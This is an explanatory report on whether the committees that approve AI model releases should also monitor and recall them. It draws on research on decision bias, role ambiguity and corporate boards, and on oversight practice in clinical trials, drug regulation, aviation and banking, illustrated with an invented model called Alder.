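Before the warning, the odds of a defect are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. The committee recalls the model only if it puts the probability of a defect above 25 percent, which is odds of 1 to 3. To reach that, it must judge the warning to be more than 19/3, or about 6.3, times as likely with the defect as without it. The next table shows what happens if members always judge a warning to be half as strong as it is.

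| True strength of the warning | Chance of a defect, read correctly | Chance of a defect, read at half strength | Effect on the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times likelier | 17% | 10% | None; the model stays on sale either way |
| 8 times likelier | 30% | 17% | The committee wrongly keeps the model on sale |
| 12 times likelier | 39% | 24% | The committee wrongly keeps the model on sale |
| 20 times likelier | 51% | 34% | None; the committee recalls the model either way |

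A biased committee that treats warnings as half as strong as they are decides differently from a fair one only when a warning is between about 6.3 and 12.7 times more likely if the release is unsafe than if it is safe. Outside that range, the two committees act alike. This is one reason a record of sensible recalls can't rule out bias, since the members may have faced only obvious cases.

The error may also delay a recall without preventing it. If a second, independent warning of the same strength arrived, even the biased committee would put the chance of a defect at 46 percent and act. The harm done between the two warnings might be tolerable with a chatbot that flatters people, but a model that helps attackers break into computer systems could do a lot of damage in a week.

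Concern for reputation could also produce this result. The members might read the warning correctly, put the chance at 30 percent, and then raise the limit to 35 percent. An auditor could detect the change if the committee had written down the original limit. Misjudging the warning's strength is harder to detect, because reasonable experts often disagree about how reliable a warning is. Early experiments found that setting limits in advance can reduce escalation, but a limit on the final probability still lets members argue about every estimate used to reach it.

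The halving in this example is an assumption. The experiments measure dollars and employee ratings, and there is no sound way to infer from an extra $1.42 million for a failing division how badly a committee would misread a security warning. The real bias could be much smaller, or absent in a committee that has practised handling warnings.

### Why the approvers might judge better

The people who approved a model usually know the most about it. Alder's committee knows that a tester asked for two more weeks because all the attacks were in English, so its members could connect that request with the translated prompts within minutes. A new group might spend days finding the file. Newcomers might also mistake a strong warning for a weak one because they lack experience, which is the same error the biased committee makes in the example. A developer deciding whether to replace its approvers therefore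 has to weigh their bias against their knowledge of the model.

Fear of blame can also make approvers more cautious. People may forgive a committee for missing a problem nobody had noticed, but are less likely to forgive it for ignoring a written warning. California's lawsuit against OpenAI includes a similar accusation. A committee worried about such an accusation might recall a model if it saw a 15 percent chance of a defect. In the example, it would then recall the model even after misreading the warning, but it would also recall more sound models.

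It may also help to judge members by how they reached a decision (process accountability) rather than by how it turned out (outcome accountability). An auditor would then ask whether Alder's committee had looked at the raw sample, considered attacks in other languages and heard from the tester it had turned down. Members would not lose credit merely because a well-reasoned approval had gone wrong, so they would have less reason to hide the problem.

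According to *Process Accountability, Information Search, Time*, Simonson and Staw (1992) found that process accountability, but not outcome accountability, reduced escalation. They suggested that people think more carefully when they expect to explain their reasoning. But later researchers found no effect when they followed the original materials and procedure as closely as they could, or when they tried again with a larger sample and a stronger form of accountability.

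The wider research on accountability is also mixed. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) found benefits from process accountability in three studies of judgement, but challenged the view that it is always better. A meta-analysis, *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance*, found that neither outcome nor process accountability was directly superior for performance in general. The meta-analysis addresses a broader question than whether people will abandon a failing decision, but it gives no reason to expect a large benefit.

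Process accountability may also work too slowly for an emergency. *Process Accountability, Information Search, Time* argues that it needs time to take effect and should work better at later stages. It might improve a committee's monthly review of a released model but do little for staff who have 30 minutes to decide whether to pause one. It is still worth using, because good records of how a committee reached its decisions help an auditor even if writing them doesn't reduce bias.

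### From individuals to committees

Most of this evidence concerns individuals reviewing their own choices, so it applies most directly to a chief executive who makes the final decision, as at OpenAI, or to the two officials who approve Anthropic's Risk Reports. It applies less directly to OpenAI's SAG, because the SAG advises and its members may serve for only a year. It applies even less directly to the SSC if the SSC has merely let a release proceed without objecting.

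Voting in a group could weaken the effect. Each member may feel only partly responsible for the approval, and a member who had doubts can raise them again when a warning arrives. But shared responsibility can also make members less willing to act, since each may expect someone else to propose the recall. Members may also avoid embarrassing colleagues they have to keep working with. Researchers have observed escalation in groups as well as individuals, but when they compare teams with single raters, the results vary with the decision and with who is judging.

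A new committee member may also feel bound by the months that colleagues have spent on a model. Białek and colleagues cite research in which people were more likely to go on eating a bland cake when someone else had put time, effort and money into baking it. Białek and colleagues did not think this explained their own results, though, because their participants preferred the more successful product.

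Armstrong's role-playing exercise in *Social Irresponsibility in Management* more closely resembles a committee deciding on a recall. Groups received a case about a dangerous drug that was already on the market. None of the 57 groups playing the managers in the standard version was willing to withdraw the drug, and 79 percent took active steps to prevent its removal. In a questionnaire describing the decision, 97 percent of respondents called it irresponsible.

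These groups were new to the case, so a wish to defend their own earlier approval is unlikely to explain their reluctance. Armstrong attributed it to the power of the managerial role. If he was right, replacing Alder's five managers with five others would leave much of the problem in place, because the new managers would also feel responsible for the company's profits. Moving the decision to people with a different job might help more. However, the exercise involved no real patients or lawsuits, and actual managers might be more careful.

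A developer could test its own committee more directly by showing real warnings, with model names removed where possible, to the approvers and to equally experienced staff who had no part in the approval. Before any discussion, each person would estimate how much more likely the warning would be if the model had a serious defect than if it did not. If the approvers' estimates were consistently about half as high as the others', and later investigations showed that the others were closer to the truth, the company would have good reason to take recall decisions away from the approvers. If the two groups gave similar estimates, the company should look for other causes of any slow recalls, first checking the assumptions both groups share and how warnings reach the committee.

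## What does research on role ambiguity say about committees with two jobs?

Even an unbiased committee can be slow to recall a model if its members don't know who is supposed to act. Research on work roles links this uncertainty to somewhat worse performance, but nearly all of it concerns individual employees. The closest research on groups with two jobs is about company boards, which both advise managers and monitor them. It suggests that managers tell a strict board less, which is a different danger from unclear roles.

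### What counts as ambiguity or conflict

Robert Kahn and colleagues set out much of the theory in their 1964 book *Organizational Stress*. They treated a job as a set of expectations from other people, such as a boss, colleagues or customers. Role conflict arises when these expectations clash, and role ambiguity arises when the person doing the job has too little information about them. In its summary of later research, QIC-WD also counts it as role conflict when a role clashes with someone's own values, or when the person lacks the training or resources to meet a demand.

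Rizzo, House and Lirtzman (1970) turned these ideas into a questionnaire of 14 statements, six about ambiguity and eight about conflict. People rate how true each statement is of their job. The statements below paraphrase McGraw Hill's *Self Exercise*, a ten-item adaptation of the questionnaire. The last column applies them to the committee that approved Alder, the invented model whose filter began to leak.

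| Statement | What it measures | How it might apply to Alder's committee |
|---|---|---|
| I'm sure how much authority I have | Ambiguity, if the person disagrees | Members don't know whether they can switch off the day-25 tool |
| I know how my employer will judge me for a raise or promotion | Ambiguity, if the person disagrees | The head of product can't tell whether a recall would help or hurt her career |
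| I'm confident that I divide my time properly | Ambiguity, if the person disagrees | Members don't know how much time to spend on released models |
| I work with groups that operate very differently | Conflict, if the person agrees | Testers want two more weeks and the sales team wants a date |
| I have to get around a rule to finish an assignment | Conflict, if the person agrees | The launch can't happen on time unless someone skips a required test |
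| What I do tends to please one person and not another | Conflict, if the person agrees | Restricting Alder would satisfy the analyst and anger customers |

Rizzo and colleagues could statistically distinguish role ambiguity from role conflict in managers' answers. *An Analysis of Role Conflict and Ambiguity Scales* (Luthans and Rosenkrantz, 1982) broadly confirmed this with 540 employees of five organisations, including a factory and a campus police department. However, the conflict statements fitted together less well than the ambiguity ones. Later researchers built new scales, including Wright State University's *Role Stressor Scales*, to fix problems with the older measures.

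Luthans and Rosenkrantz also found that people with a stronger wish for social approval reported less ambiguity, at an average correlation of −0.26. They found no such pattern for conflict. Admitting that you don't know what your job is can be embarrassing, and a safety committee's members might be just as reluctant to do it. A promise of anonymity wouldn't reassure them much, because the committee has only five members.

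### How closely unclear jobs go with poor performance

Tubre and Collins (2000), in *Jackson and Schuler (1985) revisited*, combined studies of job performance and found that performance had a correlation of −0.21 with role ambiguity and −0.07 with role conflict. If employees were divided in half by how clear their jobs are, and separately by how well they perform, a correlation of −0.21 would put about 60 percent of those with clear jobs in the better-performing half, compared with about 40 percent of those with unclear jobs. For role conflict, the figures would be about 53 percent of those with less conflict and 47 percent of those with more.

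The link between role ambiguity and performance varied with the type of job and with who rated the performance. In Jackson and Schuler's earlier analysis, people's ratings of their own performance had a correlation of −0.37 with ambiguity and −0.03 with role conflict. When somebody else rated them, the correlations were −0.12 and −0.11. So in that analysis ambiguity looked much worse than conflict mainly when people judged themselves, perhaps because someone who is unsure what the job requires is also unsure of doing it well.

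These figures describe individuals and don't show that unclear duties cause poor work, because managers may give clearer instructions to employees they already rate highly. The conflict scale is also very broad. Employees score higher on it if they work on unnecessary tasks, which has little to do with approving a model and then monitoring it. So the weak result for conflict doesn't show that combining these two duties is harmless.

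The findings may not apply equally to senior people, but there is little reason to assume that executives on a safety committee are either immune to ambiguity or especially prone to it. Kahn and colleagues suggested that ambiguity would be greater near the top of an organisation, where jobs depend more directly on outside events. Senior people would also have more power to resolve conflicting demands. But Jackson and Schuler found no meaningful link between rank and either ambiguity or conflicting demands in five studies, and only limited support for the idea that rank changes their effects.

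Jackson and Schuler found that feedback from other people correlated more strongly with lower role ambiguity (−0.58) than with lower role conflict (−0.31). People who took part in decisions also tended to have less of both. In one field experiment they describe, a researcher gave hospital nursing staff more say in decisions. The link between having more say and lower ambiguity and conflict was weak after three months and moderate after six.

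The finding on feedback is relevant to separating approval from monitoring because a committee that only approves releases may never learn which of its approvals went wrong. If Alder's developer gave monitoring to a new group, it would need to keep sending the results to the people who vote on launches, or they might become less sure of what a good approval looks like. This is an inference from studies of ordinary jobs, but sending the results would take little effort.

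### Why managers might tell a strict board less

Company boards face a similar problem because they both advise and monitor the chief executive. *Asking Directors About Their Dual Roles* (Adams, 2009) explains a model that Adams published with Daniel Ferreira in 2007. In the model, the chief executive knows things that the board doesn't. Sharing them improves the board's advice, which the chief executive values, but also helps the board monitor the chief executive more closely. If the board is too independent, the chief executive may decide that the advice isn't worth the scrutiny and withhold the information. Shareholders can then do better with a friendlier board, which monitors less strictly but makes better-informed decisions.

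An invented example shows how this could work in a safety committee. Suppose Alder's head of product discovers before launch that the filter fails more often when the service is busy. The committee's advice on fixing it would be worth 10 points to her, but she would lose 40 if the launch were delayed. If the committee would delay the launch in 10 percent of such cases, she expects to lose 4 points from delay, so she tells it. If it would delay half the time, she expects to lose 20, so she says nothing. She stays silent whenever the chance of delay is above 25 percent. The stricter committee therefore never hears about the fault and doesn't delay the launch.

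The committee could change this calculation by checking the raw test data itself. Suppose it has a 30 percent chance of finding the fault that way, and she would lose 50 points if caught hiding it. She would then lose 15 points on average by staying silent, so she gains by speaking up unless the chance of delay is above 62.5 percent. A committee with its own access to the data can therefore be much stricter before she has a reason to stay silent.

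The model gives a reason to keep the two jobs together. The chief executive shares information with the board to get advice, so a board that left the advising to a consultant would be less able to monitor. A safety committee that approves releases has an even stronger way to get information, because it can refuse to vote until it has seen the test results. A separate monitoring group would have no vote to withhold, so the company would have to give it a right to the same records.

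*Biased Boards* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) presents a more recent model, in which shareholders can also encourage openness by giving the chief executive more shares. This weakens the temptation to expand the company for its own sake, and shareholders often combine it with choosing a friendly board. At an AI developer, the extra shares could backfire, because they would align a manager with the other shareholders but also give her more to lose from a delayed launch.

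### What happens on real boards

Adams surveyed directors and chief executives of Sweden's publicly traded companies in 2005 and received 628 replies, a response rate of about a third. Directors who often advised the chief executive felt better informed and more active in discussions, while those who saw themselves mainly as monitors felt they participated less. This fits the model, but the survey measures directors' beliefs about their boards, and chief executives may ask for advice from directors who already talk a lot.

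Adams also found that directors on boards with more power to make decisions saw monitoring as less important relative to advising. If safety committees behaved similarly, giving one a vote on releases might lead its members to think of themselves mainly as decision-makers and pay less attention to models already released. This is a guess based on a survey of company directors, whose decisions cover far more than product safety.

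*The Costs of Intense Board Monitoring* (Faleye, Hoitash and Hoitash, 2010) covers American companies in the S&P 1500 stock index from 1998 to 2006. It classes a board as monitoring intensively if most of its independent directors sit on at least two of the three committees for audit, pay and nominating directors. These boards were more likely to replace the chief executive after poor results. Their companies also had less excess executive pay and more reliable earnings figures, so the monitoring seems to have worked.

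But the same companies made worse acquisitions and took longer to complete them. They spent less on research and development, or produced lower-quality patents, and their market value was lower relative to their assets. The losses were larger at companies that needed more advice from their directors. In the journal version, *The costs of intense board monitoring* (2011), the researchers also report more short-term thinking among managers. They argue that a chief executive who doesn't see the board as supportive will avoid risky projects.

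The companies did not assign these directors to committees at random, and a company may have put its directors on more oversight committees because it was in trouble. The directors may also have had too little time, a problem researchers call role overload and treat as separate from role ambiguity and role conflict.

A developer should be careful about treating the lower market value as a reason to monitor less. Shareholders lose money when a company is too cautious, but much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people. Taking on fewer risky projects could therefore benefit the public while costing investors money. Safety committee members need enough time and information for both jobs, since directors who monitored more effectively appear to have advised less well.

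### The German supervisory board

A German stock corporation has a management board, which runs the company, and a supervisory board, which appoints the managers, monitors them and approves some of their decisions. The Stock Corporation Act bars the supervisory board from taking over management, but it also requires a list of transaction types that need the board's consent, such as acquisitions above a certain size. If the supervisory board refuses, the managers can ask the shareholders to decide, and need three-quarters of the votes cast to override the refusal.

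Nobody can serve on the management board and the supervisory board at once. A supervisory board member may stand in for a missing manager for up to a year, but can't act as a supervisor during that time. A manager who leaves a listed company must normally wait two years before joining its supervisory board, although shareholders with more than a quarter of the votes can propose an exception. These rules make it harder for people to supervise their own management.

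They don't stop the supervisory board from reviewing its own consent. If the board agrees to an acquisition that goes badly, it then has to judge whether the managers misled it and whether the company should claim damages from them, even though an inquiry might reveal that the board missed obvious warnings. By law, the board's consent doesn't release managers from liability, so they can't use it as an excuse. A similar rule at an AI developer would stop a product team from answering every complaint by pointing to the safety committee's vote.

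If Alder's developer copied the German arrangement, all five managers would lose their seats. The new members would have no launches of their own to protect, and the launch could not proceed without their approval. At OpenAI, by contrast, a release can proceed if the SSC stays silent. On day 40, however, the new members would still be judging a release they had voted for. They would also rely heavily on managers for information, which brings back the problem in Adams and Ferreira's model.

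The German list of transactions is one way to make a committee's powers clearer. Sweden's corporate governance code is looser. As Adams describes it, a board may decide day-to-day matters but must not intervene so much that the managing director no longer really holds the position. Sensible directors could disagree about where that line falls. They could more easily agree on whether a transaction is on a list, though a list can omit something that nobody foresaw. A rule requiring consent for every new tool would have applied to Alder's day-25 change, while one limited to "significant" changes might not have.

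### Clearer duties or different people

None of this research was on AI developers, so we can only infer what it means for their safety committees. The best-supported inference is that a developer should write down who can restrict a model, what evidence they need to do so, and who must report problems to them. Written rules are associated with less role ambiguity in ordinary jobs, and trying them takes little effort.

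Written rules may work less well for specialists. Jackson and Schuler cite research in which formal rules increased conflict for employees who already followed professional norms. If Alder's charter required a restriction based on 200 sampled requests, a statistician might think the sample too small and have to choose between the charter and her own standards. Asking the specialists to help write the rule could prevent some of these conflicts.

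Clear rules wouldn't resolve the conflict Alder's committee faces on day 40 between its duty to product teams and its duty to restrict a leaking model. The developer could remove the duty to product teams and also stop tying members' bonuses to releases. The role research didn't test either change, so the main argument for them is that they remove the source of the conflict. A separate reason to replace the members is that new people might be less prone to escalation of commitment.

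### When each group thinks the other is watching

Separating approval from monitoring can itself create ambiguity. Suppose Alder's developer keeps its safety committee for approvals and sets up a monitoring group, loosely modelled on the committees that watch clinical trials. The monitors check whether the filter stays within its 5 percent limit. After day 25, the filter still lets through only 4 percent of harmful requests, but the new tool makes each of those requests much more dangerous. The monitors assume the committee considered this danger before allowing the tool. The committee never saw the tool and assumes the monitors would report anything worrying.

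Two groups can then do worse than one. Suppose a single committee with full responsibility would catch 90 percent of serious problems. If two groups each relaxed because of the other and caught only 60 percent, together they would catch 84 percent, assuming their mistakes were unrelated. To beat the single committee, each would have to catch more than about 68 percent. If both relied on the same faulty summary, they would tend to miss the same problems, and each would have to catch an even higher share.

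These numbers are invented. A questionnaire like Rizzo's could miss the problem completely, because every member of both groups might honestly report clear responsibilities while being certain that the tool is somebody else's job. None of the studies above measured whether a committee's remit was clear in this sense. Faleye and colleagues counted committee seats, Adams asked directors how they saw their own roles, and the role questionnaires covered people's own jobs.

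A developer could check by giving members of both groups the same short scenarios and asking them separately who should act and by when. One scenario could describe the day-25 tool, and another a leak just above the limit. If the monitors and the committee each name the other, the company has found a gap it can close before a real warning arrives.

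## How do medicine, aviation and banking divide approval from monitoring?

In medicine, aviation and banking, the people who approve something risky usually help monitor it afterwards. The fields differ mainly in who else monitors it and how much power they have. Large clinical trials often have an outside committee that sees results hidden from everyone else, and banks have reviewers who took no part in making the loans they review. The US drug regulator has a safety office, but the office that approves drugs has traditionally had more influence. In aviation, the agency that certified the Boeing 737 MAX also decided whether the aircraft could keep flying after one crashed.

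### Clinical trials

Before researchers test a new drug on people, an ethics committee (in the United States, an institutional review board) has to approve the trial. The committee checks that the risks are reasonable and that volunteers will get an honest explanation of them, and it normally reviews the trial again at least once a year. It both approves and monitors the trial, like the committee for the hypothetical model Alder.

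Many large trials also have a data monitoring committee (DMC), a group of outside experts who examine the results while the trial is running. They advise the sponsor (the company or public body responsible for the trial) on whether to continue, change or stop it. The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) recommends that members have no other part in the trial and no financial tie to the sponsor beyond their fee. It also advises against appointing people known for strong views on the treatment. By that standard, Alder's five managers would be poor choices as monitors.

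The data monitoring committee (DMC) is often the only oversight group that can compare patients who got the drug with patients who didn't. Suppose 1,000 people join a trial, half take the drug and half take a placebo, and 30 have heart attacks. The ethics committee would normally see only the total, which might be ordinary for patients of that age. The DMC could see that 22 of the 30 were taking the drug. If the drug made no difference, a split at least that uneven would happen less than 2 percent of the time.

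Outside advisers first proposed a formal monitoring committee in 1967 to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research. According to FDA, the advisers believed that people closely involved in designing and running a trial could not be fully objective about early signs of trouble. Knowing which treatment is ahead can also change how those people run the rest of the trial, which was a scientific reason to keep the results from them.

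So the advisers separated monitoring from running the trial. They were not trying to take monitoring away from ethics committees, for which the US government wrote formal requirements only in the 1970s. This history helps explain why the duties of monitors and ethics committees overlap.

### Where trial oversight has fallen short

Ethics committees have often been better at approving trials than at checking on them later. *Institutional Review Boards* (1998), a report by the US health department's Office of Inspector General, drew on discussions with representatives of about 75 of these committees. It found that their later reviews were often hurried and superficial, and that members rarely visited research sites. In an earlier inquiry, the Office had found that one research project continued for six weeks after its ethics committee suspended it.

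The inspectors explained that new proposals took up most of the boards' time and that many members lacked the expertise to assess results. They also described a tradition of trusting researchers, in which a board's job was to set up protections at the start rather than police the research. These explanations had little to do with members defending their earlier votes, and replacing the members would have done little about any of this. The inspectors did not audit individual boards or claim that abuse was widespread.

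NIH began to require data monitoring committees for large, late-stage trials at several sites if the trials posed a risk to participants. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Data and Safety Monitoring Boards in NIH Clinical Trials* (2013) examined the records of 399 closed meetings from 39 of these trials. The committees recommended stopping seven trials, four because the treatment proved ineffective and three because researchers could not recruit enough people. All seven ended, which shows that NIH acted on advice to stop. But no committee in the sample advised ending a trial because the treatment was harming people, which would have been a closer parallel to recalling a dangerous model.

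A data monitoring committee (DMC) can usually only advise. Eckstein, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Charting the content of data monitoring committee charters for clinical trials*, read the charters of 13 committees and found that all were advisory. Only two charters covered disagreements with the sponsor or the trial's leaders. One provided for an outside arbitrator, and the other let the committee disband but forbade its members to announce what they had recommended. The sample was small, partly because many researchers did not share their charters.

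According to MRCT Center's *Navigating Interactions Between DMCs and IRBs* (2021), a summary of a meeting of people involved in trials, data monitoring committees (DMCs) and ethics committees rarely communicate directly. The DMC advises the sponsor, and the sponsor tells the ethics committee what it has decided, sometimes without the reasons. If the sponsor rejects advice to stop, the ethics committee may not know the DMC's concerns when deciding whether the trial can continue.

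In practice, either group may pause a trial over safety, and both monitor recruitment. Some people at the meeting wanted more direct contact between the two groups, but others thought this could overwhelm the ethics committee with data or reveal results it shouldn't see. One network of researchers has a compromise in which sponsors must forward the DMC's recommendations separately from their own decisions, and a liaison helps when something unexpected happens. OpenAI could easily copy the forwarding rule by sending SAG's advice straight to the SSC.

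### Why checking often needs a plan

If a clinical trial's data monitoring committee looks at the results often enough, it will eventually see a worrying difference that is due to chance. Statisticians therefore plan the number of looks in advance and adjust the thresholds for concern to keep the overall risk of a false alarm low.

Alder's committee would need something similar if it had to restrict the model whenever a sample of 200 requests breached the 5 percent limit. Suppose the filter is within its limit, with a true rate of 4 percent, and an analyst draws a new sample every week. About 18 percent of the samples will still exceed 5 percent by chance. Over ten weeks, the chance of at least one false alarm is 86 percent. The committee might start to ignore the alarms, and then miss a real one.

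Larger samples or combining several weeks of results would reduce this problem. The developer could also impose a brief restriction after one bad sample, then draw a second sample before deciding whether to extend it. But this makes sense only if a brief restriction does little harm to customers.

### Drug regulation before and after Vioxx

The FDA approves new drugs and monitors them after they go on sale. Its Office of New Drugs reviews applications, while a separate safety office studies reports of harm from drugs already in use. *Drug Safety* (2006), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that both offices worked on safety after approval. When the safety office identified a problem, the Office of New Drugs, which had approved the drug, had the power to decide what to do about it.

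This arrangement came under pressure after September 2004, when the drug company Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. The Institute of Medicine's *The Future of Drug Safety* (2007), first released in September 2006, described a loss of public confidence in the FDA after drug withdrawals, apparent delays in warning the public and a perceived rush to approve drugs. The FDA had requested the inquiry. It had also set up a Drug Safety Oversight Board, one of several steps it announced in 2004 and 2005, according to an FDA notice.

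The Institute of Medicine's panel proposed closer cooperation between the drug review and safety offices, rather than the separate drug safety office that some members of Congress wanted, Applied Clinical Trials reported. A member of the safety staff would join the team reviewing each new drug, and the two offices would share authority over safety actions after approval. The panel wanted a more balanced view of a drug's risks and benefits throughout its life. It also wanted to reduce the friction between the offices, because that friction had marginalized the safety staff.

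The panel's approach makes sense for a drug that helps some people and hurts others. If officials are responsible only for safety, critics will blame them for every injury but not credit them for the patients the drug has saved, so the officials may restrict it too readily. The reviewers understand the drug's benefits but may be slow to admit that they missed a risk. When the two groups share authority, each has to persuade the other.

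Shared authority can also cause deadlock. If the two offices disagree and neither can act alone, the drug stays on sale under the old conditions. At an AI developer, the same rule would let whoever had approved a model veto restrictions on it. The company could avoid this by letting either group impose a short-term restriction alone and requiring both to agree before lifting it.

### What the 2007 law changed

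Congress responded with the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007. The law gave the FDA stronger powers over companies after approval, including the power to require safety studies and label changes. It did not create an independent safety agency. According to HHS, it required a report on how the FDA had responded to the Institute of Medicine, including on working relationships between the offices that review drugs and those that handle safety after approval.

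The safety office gained influence slowly. GAO's *Drug Safety* (2009) found that the FDA had transferred only one authority to it from the Office of New Drugs, which covered drugs not yet on the market. Officials planned to transfer two more, covering the review of certain safety studies after approval, but had no date. They thought the safety office first needed more staff and more experience leading the work it had already taken over.

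Most of the employees GAO interviewed from the two offices thought the safety office's role had grown since 2006, but most of those from the safety office thought the Office of New Drugs still carried more weight in decisions. These are opinions, and people may overestimate how much influence their own office should have. The evaluation is also old and does not show whether patients would have been safer under a separate agency.

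The FDA's experience suggests that monitors need more than a formal right to take part. The Office of New Drugs already had more authority than the monitoring office, and it was building its own ability to monitor drugs by creating safety managers in each of its 17 divisions. At an AI developer, a new monitoring group might likewise have too few staff to challenge the product and research teams. If the company withheld power until the group had experience, the group might never get that experience.

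### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new aircraft types in the United States and can ground them if they prove unsafe. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* reports that Boeing employees did some of the certification work for the FAA and that the agency sometimes overruled its own technical experts. The 737 MAX entered service in 2017.

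In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed in Indonesia, partly because of MCAS, a system that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. On 7 November the FAA issued a directive telling pilots to review what to do if the nose dropped unexpectedly. The directive did not mention MCAS (Aerospace America, 2019).

The FAA then projected 15 more fatal accidents over the aircraft's service life if nobody changed the system, FlightGlobal reported. Good Morning America put that life at about 45 years. The FAA also concluded that 99 out of 100 crews could follow the directive and react successfully within 10 seconds, according to AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019).

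The analysis was dated 3 December 2018, and the FAA let the aircraft keep flying. ProgramBusiness' *FAA Knew Boeing's 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights*, which reposted press coverage, described another document from that month, in which the FAA expected Boeing to test and install new software within roughly seven months. The FAA considered the risk acceptable until then if crews knew what to do. On 10 March 2019 a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people and bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later.

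Fifteen accidents in 45 years averages one every three years, and the fleet was still fairly small in 2018, so officials may have thought a crash in the next seven months unlikely. But the estimate depends heavily on how well crews react. If every projected accident began with a crew that failed to react in time, a failure rate of 10 crews in 100, instead of 1 in 100, would raise the projection from 15 accidents to 150. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents independently of the FAA, found that pilots in both crashes had faced multiple alarms and alerts, Good Morning America reported.

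An AI developer could make a similar mistake if it estimated the harm from attackers getting past a filter by assuming that its monitoring staff would catch 99 percent of them. The estimate would look precise but depend on a number that nobody had tested under realistic conditions.

### What congressional investigators concluded

The House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) blamed the crashes on faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". Democratic staff wrote the report, as WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures* noted, so it wasn't a bipartisan finding.

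The committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, had earlier said the FAA "rolled the dice" with public safety, according to Roll Call's *FAA review predicted fatalities after first Boeing 737 Max crash* (2019). The agency replied that it had used the analysis to validate its decision to issue a directive. That is a reasonable use, but it doesn't explain why the directive was enough.

Officials may have kept the MAX flying to protect their earlier certification, or they may simply have had too much faith in the directive or worried about the cost of grounding a popular aircraft. There is some evidence that the FAA was reviewing its own work. After the first crash, the FAA office that supervised Boeing produced an oversight report on MCAS, which the House Transportation Committee discussed in its final report. The people who re-examined the system therefore probably included some who had been responsible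 for overseeing it. After the second crash, China grounded the MAX within a day and the European Union within two, both before the FAA. Neither had led the certification, which may explain why they acted sooner, but they also had less reason to protect an American manufacturer.

The House committee recommended a more aggressive structure for certification and oversight at the FAA, according to AVweb's *House Committee Faults Boeing, FAA For MAX Crashes*. The FAA promised to work with the committee on improvements. In December 2020 Congress passed a law that gave the agency more control over the company employees who do certification work on its behalf. Better certification should keep more dangerous aircraft out of service, but the FAA still has to judge its own decision when an aircraft it certified crashes.

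### Bank loans

A bank's business staff find a borrower and propose a loan, an analyst studies the borrower, and a manager or committee with the authority to lend approves or rejects it. *General credit risk management* (2026), from the Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from many countries, sets out how supervisors should expect banks to handle the steps that follow. In April 2025 the committee revised its credit risk principles, first published 25 years earlier, to bring them into line with its other current rules, according to its *Principles for the Management of Credit Risk* (2025).

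After a bank lends money, the business unit that made the loan normally stays responsible for it, often with a support team. That responsibility includes keeping the loan file up to date and getting recent financial information from the borrower. The bank should also assign specific people to monitor the loan's quality. The Basel Committee warns that some of them may have a conflict of interest, especially if the bank rewards them for lending volume or short-term profits.

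To guard against this, people outside the unit that made a loan should set or confirm the loan's risk rating. Independent reviewers also examine individual loans and judge whether the staff responsible are monitoring them properly. The reviewers should report to the board, to a committee with audit responsibilities, or to senior managers who have no authority to lend. Internal auditors then check whether the bank has followed its own rules.

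This lets people who know the borrower keep watching the loan, but they can't be the only judges of whether it is still sound. Alder's developer could do the same. The committee would keep monitoring the model, and someone outside the committee and the product team would have to confirm each month that its risk rating was still right. If the rating got worse, the model would go on a watchlist for closer checks, even if it had not breached its 5 percent limit.

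The Basel principles also require a clear process for granting, changing or renewing a loan. A bank that followed them could not let a business unit greatly raise a credit limit on its own as a minor adjustment. Alder's developer had no equivalent process for the retraining on day 12 or the new tool on day 25.

### When a loan goes bad

A bank usually can't just recall a loan, because the borrower may have spent the money. It can tighten the terms, claim the collateral or agree a new repayment plan. The business unit, a specialist team or both may handle this work, which bankers call a workout. But when a bank has serious credit problems, the Basel Committee considers it important to separate workouts from the unit that made the loans. It says a specialist team's extra resources, expertise and focus normally improve the results.

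That reasoning applies even if the original lenders are unbiased. The study of banks whose top managers left, described earlier, gives another reason to bring in new people, but a specialist team may do better just because it handles bad loans every day. An AI developer with several released models could get the same benefit from staff who specialise in repairing and withdrawing them, regardless of who approved the models.

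The Basel principles describe a common failure in loans shared by several banks, where some rely too heavily on the lead bank's analysis. The Basel Committee wants each bank to do its own analysis. A company that builds another developer's model into its products could make the same mistake by accepting the developer's safety tests without checking how the finished product behaves.

The committee acknowledges that very small banks may struggle to arrange an independent assessment. In smaller banks, a few people may do several jobs, but those who handle sensitive tasks, such as sending out funds, should still report to managers who are independent of both finding borrowers and approving loans. A small AI developer could copy that reporting line even if it couldn't afford a separate monitoring team. The principles describe good practice, but they don't show how many banks follow them or how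 well they work.

### Comparing the four cases

The table shows who holds each power. For clinical trials, a recall means stopping or pausing the trial.

| Case | Approves | Monitors | Can recall or restrict | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical trials | An ethics committee | The ethics committee periodically; a DMC with access to comparative results | The sponsor, on the DMC's advice; the ethics committee can suspend its approval | Hurried later reviews and poor communication between the groups |
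| US drugs | The FDA's Office of New Drugs | The safety office and the Office of New Drugs | The FDA; in 2006 the Office of New Drugs made the decisions | The safety office had less influence |
| US aircraft | The FAA, with help from manufacturers' employees | The FAA | The FAA | The agency judged the safety of an aircraft it had certified |
| Bank loans | Managers or committees with authority to lend | The business unit and independent reviewers | The business unit, a workout team or both | Staff may gain from lending too much |

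In clinical trials and banking, the clearest division is between the people who gain from going ahead and the people who check on them. A trial's data monitoring committee is independent of the sponsor, as a bank's credit reviewers are of the business that makes the loans. Neither field strictly separates approval from monitoring. An ethics committee does both, and the Basel principles describe credit officers who approve and manage risks.

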